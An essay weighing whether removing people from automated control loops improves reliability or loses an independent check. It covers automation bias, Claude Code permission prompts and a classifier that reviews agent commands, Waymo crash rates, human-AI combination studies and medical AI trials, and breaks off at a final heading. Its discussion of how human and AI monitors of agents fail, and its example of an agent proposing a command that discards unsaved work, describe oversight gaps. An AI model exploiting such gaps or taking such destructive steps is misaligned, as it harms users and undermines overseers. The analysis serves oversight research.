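# Removing humans from automated control loops: reliability gained or independent check lost

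## What the dispute is about

An automated control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses a situation, decides what to do, acts, and senses the result. Autopilots, chemical plants and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks by operating a computer) all run on such loops. Engineers have argued since at least the early 1980s about what a person should do in a loop that can run without one. Some regard people as the least reliable part of the system and expect removing them to improve safety. Others think a person provides an independent check that reliability figures don't measure, and that without it nothing would stop the machine's mistakes from taking effect.

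Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, contains a small and very common example. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the program in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Suppose a developer asks it to repair a failing test. The agent reads the code, concludes that some recent edits caused the failure, and proposes a command that discards every change not yet saved to the project's history. The program asks for approval, and if the developer agrees, the command runs and the agent reads the output and picks its next step.

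Thomas (2020) draws the same loop in general form in *STPA Introduction*, a set of slides on a hazard analysis method. A controller sends actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The feedback updates the controller's beliefs about the process, and an algorithm uses those beliefs to select the next action. In the example, the process is the developer's project. If the agent's beliefs omit an afternoon of unsaved work, discarding the changes looks harmless, and even a sound algorithm will choose a bad command.

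The *controller* is the person or machine that makes the decision in a control loop, which here is the agent. A *check* is a person or mechanism that can stop or reverse the controller's decision but does not make it. Here the check is the developer at the prompt. *Consequence-bearing* means being harmed by a bad outcome, punishable for it, or obliged to answer for it. None of these applies to the agent, but all three apply to the developer, who loses the afternoon's work and may have to explain the loss to an employer.

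### Controller and check

*Reliability* is the measured share of cases that a controller or a check handles correctly under stated conditions. It largely determines who should be the controller. If the agent picks the wrong command in 2 of 100 cases, and the developer, typing the commands herself, would do so in 5, the agent should be the controller, provided that those cases resemble the work to come and the errors are about equally harmful.

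If the developer is put back at the prompt to review the agent's commands, what matters is how many of its two bad commands she stops and how many of its ninety-eight good ones she holds up, rather than her own five errors in a hundred. If she stops one of the two bad commands, she halves the harm, even though she is the worse controller. A second agent with a far better record than hers would prevent none of the harm if it approved those same two commands.

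What that second agent lacks is *independence*, a property of a pair: one member's failure on a case does not make the other's failure on it more likely. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write, defend and attack software, stresses that nobody can be independent alone. The same reviewer may be independent of one programmer and share the blind spots of another. Ghanem measures this with a *coincident-failure ratio*, the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence would predict:

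ratio = P(both fail) ÷ (P(controller fails) × P(check fails))

Suppose the agent errs on 2% of commands, and the developer misses half of the bad commands that testers plant without reference to the agent's habits. If her misses are independent of the agent's errors, 1% of commands will be both wrong and approved, and the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate will be 1. If the observed rate is 2%, the ratio is 2, and her review has stopped none of the agent's errors. The ratio can also be below 1 if her review is strongest on the cases the agent gets wrong.

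In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) does a similar calculation, but with the machine checking the person. Radpour criticises LabSafety Bench, a test of whether AI models recognise laboratory hazards, whose makers judged current models unsafe to deploy because they scored below 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. A researcher who spots 80% of hazards and a model that spots 70% would together miss only 6% (0.20 × 0.30), so a model unfit to run a laboratory might still be useful as a second check. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent, though, and Radpour grants that the most dangerous situation is when people uncritically accept a wrong output.

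Chemical engineers already treat an operator's role in running a process separately from the operator's role as a safeguard. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines the term as a device, system or action that can stop an accident without being impaired by whatever started it or by any other layer. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, observes that a human can cause an accident or be a layer of protection against it. GE Digital's software manual *Safeguards and IPLs* gives an example in which a low-level alarm plus an operator's response counts as a layer with a failure probability of 0.1. Few people would want a controller that failed one time in ten, but a layer that stops nine out of ten of the accidents that reach it is valuable if it meets the conditions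 listed in the trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*: the operator who responds must not have caused the trouble, there must be time to act, and the alarm and the written steps must be clear.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when she approves each action, *on the loop* when she watches and can intervene, and *out of the loop* when she does neither. Usage varies. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), count anyone involved in a particular decision as in the loop, including people whom others would describe as on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review results in aggregate. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of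 an elevator. If the task is to move the car to a requested floor, the human operator is no longer in the loop, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is.

These labels describe when a person acts, but not what that person can change. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, illustrate the possibilities with a route planner. A driver who can only accept or ignore the planned route does not influence what the planner computes. A driver who picks from several routes completes the decision, and one who answers a series of questions about the trip shapes the decision throughout. In the terms used here, the driver who can only accept or ignore a route is a check, and the driver who chooses among routes is part of the controller.

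People move from one level of oversight to the next gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by a user's 750th session. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic interprets these trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That interpretation is reasonable, although an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment.

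Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate does not prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans and click through prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. The prompt for a shell command can also offer the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which hands the review of later actions to a second AI model. In August 2026 Anthropic made that mode the default on its main subscription plans, partly because in a controlled study the second model had caught far more dangerous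 commands than people did. The company chose the new default deliberately, but much of the shift away from human approval had already happened through users who were trying to finish their work and had no view on how much supervision an agent needs.

A person can also remain in the loop without providing a real check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer still signs off but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that approval will turn into rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and that monitoring will weaken as people become less vigilant.

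### Bainbridge's ironies

The first clear statement of the problem was *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and cockpits by a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge argued that designers who want to eliminate the human operator as unreliable and inefficient also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. Designers also automate only what they can work out how to automate, so the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought given to how anyone is to do them.

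She acknowledged that her evidence on designers' errors was thin, because people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them and the figures were hard to interpret. But she could support her point about leftover tasks from the work itself. The operator of an automated plant has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but watching does not maintain the skills needed to take over. Watching is also hard, since vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

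Bainbridge's hardest point is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." People or other machines check a system's behaviour against its *specification*, the statement of what it is supposed to do. If designers can specify a decision fully, a computer will make it faster than the operator and take more factors into account, so the operator cannot verify it in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

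That argument is strongest when checking means redoing the controller's job, and weaker when the person checking knows something the controller does not. The developer who refuses to discard her changes doesn't have to be better than the agent at repairing tests; she only has to remember what she wrote after lunch. Bainbridge did not want a person everywhere either. She called for a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and if nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Aircraft pose a different problem because nobody can switch one off in mid-air. A pilot who overrules the automatic systems must then fly the plane, so the person checking becomes the controller at a bad moment.

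An alert and skilled watcher can still fail, because the machine's answer influences her own. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) traces the finding to work from the late 1990s by Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues on operators who deferred to an automated recommendation over their own correct judgment. The paper also describes a related complacency, in which operators under heavy load monitor less well just where they trust the aid most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. As Ghanem notes, a person who reads the machine's answer before forming a view no longer fails independently of it. The machine's error then causes the person's error. This is a *common-mode failure*,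 in which several components fail on the same case for the same reason.

### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers still require a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies that require humans to oversee algorithmic decisions or take part in them. The thinking behind such rules resembles that of a 1951 report on air traffic control, in which Paul Fitts listed what people do well, such as improvising, and what machines do well, such as routine repetition. Such lists were nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker falls into the *MABA-MABA trap* by noticing a weakness in an algorithm and adding a person to fix it, without asking how the two will perform together.

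Algorithms tend to cope badly with cases unlike those in their training data, and a person may cope well. But the person in the loop has to work at the machine's pace, from the information on its screen, perhaps after weeks in which the machine was right. Adding a person can therefore slow the system down without making it more flexible.

Crootof and colleagues recount the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which involved similar reasoning but no regulator. A new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain put it into manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. On August 21, 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel. Ten sailors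 died. The Navy found the captain at fault and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

The three law professors disagree about automation. Price expects medical AI to do a great deal of good and doubts that physicians will often improve on it, while Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. The trap exists on either view, and all three advise first stating what the person is there to do. Of the nine roles they list, an error rate is directly relevant to correcting errors, but much less relevant to giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking the blame, or slowing the process down. Designers can also make the reverse mistake of removing a human because they notice a human weakness, without asking how the remaining system will perform.

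There are four positions in this dispute. Advocates of automation hold that people err more often than a well-tested machine doing the same job, so replacing them makes the system safer. Opponents hold that a decision over other people's lives or interests belongs with someone who will suffer or be held accountable if the outcome is bad. A third group argues on political grounds that human operators are a check on the people who command them, because operators can refuse to carry out an order. A fourth group accepts that people supervise fast machines badly, and would move human judgment to the earlier choices about what to build, what to specify and where to deploy it.

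## The case that automation is the more reliable controller

The usual argument for taking people out of a control loop is that they often make mistakes, especially when the work is repetitive or fast, and that a well-tested machine makes fewer at the same task. On this view, keeping the person means losing lives, money or data that the machine would have saved.

A person who controls a system less reliably than a machine can still be a useful check on it. An advocate of removing the person altogether must therefore also show either that a machine checks better too or that the person's interventions do more harm than good. Studies of programmers provide evidence on who checks better, and medical trials provide evidence on whether a person's interventions help.

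Advocates also think the burden of proof has been in the wrong place. The news site Axios remarks in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that the usual promise to keep people involved assumes they decide better than AI, which is sometimes false. Nobody has time to approve the interception of an incoming missile, and the same article quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying he had never heard anyone object to using AI for it.

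Most control loops are slower than missile defence, but people can still fall behind when there are many decisions to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and each additional agent adds to the load. This can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong, so an organisation may not know that its human check has stopped working.

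### Permission prompts

An August 2026 study by Anthropic measured how badly a human check can perform, and helped persuade the company to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. The agent remains the controller throughout. The study compares a person checking it at the prompt with the second AI model, or classifier, that replaces them in auto mode.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed.

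The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers let through 910, nearly eight times as many as the 116 the classifier missed. They stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises older research on computer warnings, which similarly found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But some of the decline could come from which testers reached fifty prompts. Those who click through everything from the start get there sooner than those who read each prompt, so the late group may contain more careless people as well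 as more tired ones.

The testers were working in someone else's mock project and could correctly assume that no command there would hurt anybody. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more closely, so the 13.6% figure is a weaker estimate of what real users catch. The low stakes do less to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since they were equally low throughout.

Real users don't seem to read permission prompts carefully either. As noted earlier, they approve 97% of prompts but reject 39% of plans. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run more or less any code without asking. Plans arrive only occasionally and concern something users care about. Users' poor record on prompts is therefore evidence against asking them to approve dozens or hundreds of commands, but much weaker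 evidence against asking for their judgment at all.

A catch rate also needs a matching false-alarm rate, since a check that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. The August study reported no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. Anthropic's earlier engineering post on auto mode described a test of a previous version of the classifier on 10,000 actions from employees' sessions, in which it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. A blocked agent usually finds another way to do its task, so false alarms at that rate cause little disruption. The classifier's miss rate varies more between tests, and was higher than 11% on a small set of real cases.

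Anthropic also compared sessions from actual use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The severity threshold was roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Harm at or above that threshold that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

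These users had something to lose, so the objection about the testers doesn't apply to them. But auto mode was still optional, so they chose their own mode. A developer about to touch a live database has good reason to choose manual approval, so the manual sessions may have contained riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions for more trivial reasons, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower for auto mode even if it is no safer.

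Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the outcome, since by its own account business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its earlier post conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command with care. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the classifier beats typical human review, but Anthropic hasn't tested it against people who review well.

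Researchers with no interest in selling auto mode have found that reviewing well is hard even for people who try. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington on how people check an agent's record of its work. Participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs, yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

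### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis run on public streets with no person at the wheel to control the car or check the automation. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has the longest record. It reports that through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, by the company's figures. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer crashes over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent, though that comparison is based on far fewer crashes.

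Waymo calculates the human figure from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then weights the result towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the number of human injury crashes, since about 32% of them are not reported to the police. That last adjustment favours Waymo, but the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters without it.

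An outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), reached a similar answer by a different method. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund. The researchers took the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, and kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. An airbag deployment counted, for instance, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

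Results vary a good deal between cities. IIHS found a rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Results also vary by kind of crash. By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. For front-to-rear collisions, the reduction was 48%, from an expected 169 to 88. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so some are collisions in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, which better driving can only partly prevent.

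*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which insurance claims for property damage were 88% less frequent than for drivers in general and claims for bodily injury 92% less frequent. Critics object that Waymo runs a modern, well-maintained fleet, while the human average includes old cars without automatic braking. Compared with people driving the newest generation of cars, however, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

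The human average also includes people who are drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The company also knows of no public data on human taxi and ride-hailing drivers that cover a wide range of crash outcomes. For a city deciding what to allow on its streets, the average driver is the right comparison, because the average reflects who drives there now. An attentive driver can expect a smaller safety benefit from riding in a Waymo instead of driving, but no one can tell from the data how much smaller.

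All of this evidence concerns Waymo. The crash reports also include Cruise and Zoox, two other driverless-car operators, but only Waymo discloses its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. Waymo's figures also do not cover driving in snow, because the cities where it carries passengers get very little of it. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and he thought the current reporting system was too weak to monitor a large expansion.

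The crash rates from Waymo and IIHS compare a driverless car with human drivers, so they don't show how the same car would do under an attentive person's supervision. IIHS notes that monotony and misplaced trust also affect drivers who must supervise partly automated cars, which is a reason to expect little from a human supervisor in a Waymo.

### Adding a person to a better machine

Experiments that score a person, a machine and the two together can fill that gap. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that experiments with different scoring systems could be averaged. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

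The average combined two opposite results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the combinations showed losses on decisions and gains on creating content. It also notes that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which left open the possibility that the problem was limited to older systems.

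Newer studies have mostly closed it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost no overlap in the underlying studies. They used AI agents to find and read the literature, collecting 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), a shortfall no smaller than in 2024.

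Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, so the finding rests on less evidence than the total suggests. The results also varied widely between experiments. Choosing the better of the person and the AI after seeing their scores slightly favours the solo performer, since some of its lead will be luck. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the researchers treat that as a hypothesis to test.

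It may seem odd that a second opinion could make a good machine worse. The explanation is that a person with the final say can correct the machine's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right:

net gain = (1 − p) × r − p × s

A person who can override a machine improves the results only if she corrects more errors than she adds. Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and she replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. This adds 4.5 errors on average, so she must correct 45% of the machine's ten errors to break even. If the machine is right in 98 cases, the same 5% adds 4.9 errors, and there are only two for her to correct. She then makes the results worse even if she corrects both.

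As machines improve, a person can help only by becoming extremely reluctant to overrule them. In chess, for example, programs playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and programs by 2017, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

The formula applies to a person who can substitute her own answer. If she can only stop an action, her mistaken refusals cause delay, and the machine can try again. The harm from that delay depends on the loop. A developer who refuses a harmless command loses a minute, but someone who wrongly stops an interceptor may lose the city it was defending.

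The person must also choose the right cases to overrule. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) examined several medical datasets and found four, covering MRI, electrocardiograms and endoscopy, in which the AI did better than people alone and combining the two did not improve on the AI alone. In another endoscopy task the combination did better than either, because people corrected enough of the AI's errors. The losses in the pooled experiments are therefore a tendency that a particular pairing can avoid.

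### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

Advocates have pressed the argument furthest in medicine. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made the case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They think AI alone will probably soon give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, in five kinds of cognitive work: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that keeping a doctor in or on the loop to correct the AI's errors will make its performance worse.

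They offer two reasons. First, people tend to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and according to Medical Economics this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. This distrust raises s in the formula above. Second, doctors who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes, which lowers r. Researchers have already observed skill loss among endoscopists who worked with AI.

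Three studies give scores for clinicians without AI, clinicians with AI and AI alone. The earliest is a randomised trial from 2024, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half the physicians could use a language model, and the other half had only conventional resources. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. In some cases the clinician saw the AI's opinion before forming her own, and in others only afterwards.

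The newest study comes from Google. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had nine primary care physicians write management plans for 200 scenarios, then revise them if they wished after seeing an AI's recommendation. The score is the share of plans that fully matched published guidance or were an acceptable alternative.

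| Study | Measure | Clinician without AI | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial, 50 physicians | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians | Diagnostic accuracy | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 90% |
| Bergamaschi and colleagues, 9 physicians | Plans that followed guidance | 50.5% | 70.0% | Up to 84.6%, on other scenarios |

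In the 2024 trial, access to the model did not significantly change physicians' scores, even though the model scored far higher alone. *From Tool to Teammate* changed how clinicians and AI worked together, which closed most of the gap, and neither arrangement it tested differed significantly from AI alone. This weakens the strongest version of Emanuel's claim, because although the clinicians added nothing measurable to the AI's scores, there is no clear evidence that they lowered them.

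Google's comparison is looser because the best score for AI alone came from a newer model than the one the physicians consulted, on a separate set of 3,200 scenarios. The physicians' 50.5% also understates their performance, since more than half the scenarios were hospital or specialist cases outside their usual work, and doctors write short notes that omit items a guideline lists. Only 2.0% of their unaided plans contained a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose, and that fell to 1.0% with AI. An AI model graded the plans, although it agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of the plans in a calibration test. The physicians' revisions raised the rating of 25.5% of plans and lowered it for 3.0%.

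In all three studies the clinician writes the final answer, so she is the controller and the AI is her adviser. The results therefore support making the AI the controller for written cases like these. The studies don't test a doctor who can only stop an AI's order before it reaches the patient, as the developer can stop a command.

Working through written cases is also quite different from treating patients. The best evidence from real patients that Medical Economics reports is a 2023 randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. This is a full control loop, with repeated dosing decisions and a measurable effect. Patients using the AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. Automation should do best on tasks like this one, which is narrow and gives clear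 feedback.

A higher score for following guidelines does not prove that care is better. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI system improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. Clinicians were using the AI in that trial, so it is not direct evidence against AI working alone.

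The essay makes one exception, for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes. In a large Swedish randomised trial of breast screening, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women screened, compared with 5.0 without it. Their reading workload fell by 44%, with no significant rise in false positives. Patients seem to have gained from automating much of the work while keeping radiologists involved. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* nevertheless concludes that the evidence for replacing the radiologist "has not been produced".

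Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI. On the other side, the American Medical Association represents doctors, whose jobs are in question. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That is a fair question about what patients want, but it is not evidence that a doctor would make fewer mistakes.

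The case for automation is therefore strong where somebody has measured performance on the task and future cases will resemble the measured ones. On city streets without snow, and on many written diagnostic problems, machines do better than humans on average, often by a wide margin. Those averages are a good basis for choosing a controller, but a driver who crashes five times as often as a Waymo might still have braked in some cases where the Waymo did not.

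## The case that a decision-maker should bear the consequences

Some opponents of automation could accept all of Waymo's figures and still object to an empty driver's seat, because software neither suffers for its mistakes nor has to answer for them. They argue that decisions are safer when the people making them have something to lose, since those people should take more care, and that decision-makers should answer to the people they affect. A family that wrongly loses its housing benefit can demand an explanation from the official responsible and try to get her disciplined. A more reliable machine would make that mistake less likely, but when it did happen, the family would have no official to question or seek to have disciplined.

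Experiments can test the claim about care, but they cannot settle what officials owe the family, which matters a good deal for the system's design. If the family only needs someone in authority who must answer for the decision, the head of the department can do that while a machine decides the cases. But if the person who answers for a decision must also have made it, a person has to decide the cases.

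### Shared fate, punishment and explanation

Consequence-bearing takes three forms, which people often run together: shared fate, liability to punishment and a duty to explain oneself.

Shared fate means that the decision-maker suffers the same harm as the people she decides for. A pilot sits in the aircraft, so she wants a safe landing as much as the passengers do, and that motive works without anyone supervising her or assigning fault after a crash. But it does not give her the skill to land safely. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the aircraft passed primary control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled the plane, when recovery required pointing the nose down. It hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228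 people aboard died. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automatic systems, as Bainbridge would have predicted, and a stronger incentive could not have replaced the practice they lacked.

Software does not share the fate of the people who depend on it. A crash may destroy the computer in a driverless car, but the same program keeps running in the rest of the fleet, and nobody has shown that it has interests a crash could harm.

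Liability to punishment covers fines, dismissal and prison. It can reach people who are nowhere near the harm, such as a manager or an engineer, which shared fate usually cannot. It influences a decision only if the decision-maker expects someone to discover the fault and trace it to her. A developer can switch off an AI system that behaves badly, or retrain it to make it less likely to repeat the mistake. Such correction may do more for safety than punishing a person who then repeats the mistake. But a penalty deters the system only if, when it chooses, it foresees the penalty and cares about avoiding it. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because only they can answer to society in a way that contributes to justice.

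A duty to explain a choice gives the decision-maker a reason to look for evidence that others would accept before she chooses. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, separates this duty from punishment. He says we call a person responsible either because she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or because she can fittingly be resented, praised or censured. A language model can also give reasons on request, though they may not describe what led to the action. Matthias pointed out that people can learn what a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) has stored only by testing how it behaves, but he added that we cannot look into one another's heads either. A human official may be no more transparent than the machine, but she can lose her job for giving a false explanation.

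### Whether accountability makes people check

The forward-looking argument is that people who expect to answer for a choice will check it more carefully, even when a machine has recommended one. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking, is a hard test of that claim. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured the bias when little depended on the outcome. She had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft and respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right.

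Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although a glance at the instruments would have exposed each one. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The aid still improved overall performance, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 without it, but its users did much worse on the cases where a check was needed.

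In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and found less automation bias among them. In a later Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites this experiment and a 2017 experiment by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little research covers people who work with automation.

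The result has not been clearly reproduced with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test in 1998 with pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, and making them accountable had no significant effect. When the researchers went back through the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable of their own accord were more likely to double-check the automation. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also framed its results around whether people perceived themselves as accountable. The pattern among the pilots is only a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. American regulations also already make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, so an experimenter's instruction may add little to the responsibility professional pilots already feel.

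Reminding people that they are responsible can also have no effect. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to shortlist job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some participants received only general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and some learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led to more checking, and people who checked more chose more suitable applicants. Telling participants they were responsible did not increase checking. An employer who wants careful review would therefore do better to show reviewers how the system fails than to have them sign for the decision.

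These studies do not refute the forward-looking argument, because telling people they are responsible is much weaker than making them expect to face a supervisor or a court. But the 2000 experiment found the benefit in students in a laboratory, and nobody has shown that it lasts through months of routine work in which the machine is nearly always right.

### Accountability end to end

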